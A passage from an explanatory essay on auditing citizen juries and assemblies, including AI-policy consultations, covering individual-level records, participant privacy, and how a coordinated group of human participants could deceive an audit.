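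An audit needs individual answers, because before-and-after totals can hide changes of mind. Before one of the juries on patient records, 14 of 17 people wanted university researchers to have access, and 14 did afterwards. Tully and colleagues show that six people had changed their minds, three in each direction.

The 2025 industry forum on AI agents is harder to audit. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab mentioned no control group when it announced the findings, and it asked readers to contact a staff member for a full briefing. Meta links to a separate report of the results.

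Opt-in exercises need to publish the same kinds of records. California opened its Engaged California program on AI to every resident in May 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the resulting report found the strongest support for holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. To judge whether these are Californians' priorities or only the participants', a reader needs to know how many people took part and who asked them to.

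Publishing full records can endanger privacy. In an 18-person jury, someone's age, education and recruitment source might be enough to identify them. Sponsors of small groups can give the full records to an independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement and publish the test results.

### What an audit cannot detect

A coalition that lies consistently can pass most of these tests. Suppose nine members of a 100-person assembly have agreed to push through a rule. At sign-up, four say they favor it and five say they oppose it, a split much like everyone else's. At the end, all nine vote for it, and the rule passes by 52 to 48, although the other 91 members opposed it by 48 to 43.

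The records would show an assembly that matched the public and five members who changed their minds after hearing the arguments. The control group's views would not have changed, so the auditor would attribute the five changes to the discussion. If the nine varied their other answers, they would not form a cluster. The reversal count would show that the vote was close, but not why. A second assembly of 100 would help little, because two honest assemblies of that size can differ by 14 points by chance.

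The tests also can't detect a bias that affects every comparison. If the sponsor never offered a popular option, it will be missing from the main, control and second groups alike. An auditor who relies on the sponsor's files can't tell whether someone altered them before handing them over.

Evidence of this kind of deception usually has to come from people such as insiders and investigators. An insider exposed the fabricated surveys at Op4G, and investigators who could demand company documents traced the fake comments on net neutrality. Sponsors can give staff, suppliers and participants a confidential way to report problems to the auditor, and keep the original records long enough for an investigator to examine them.
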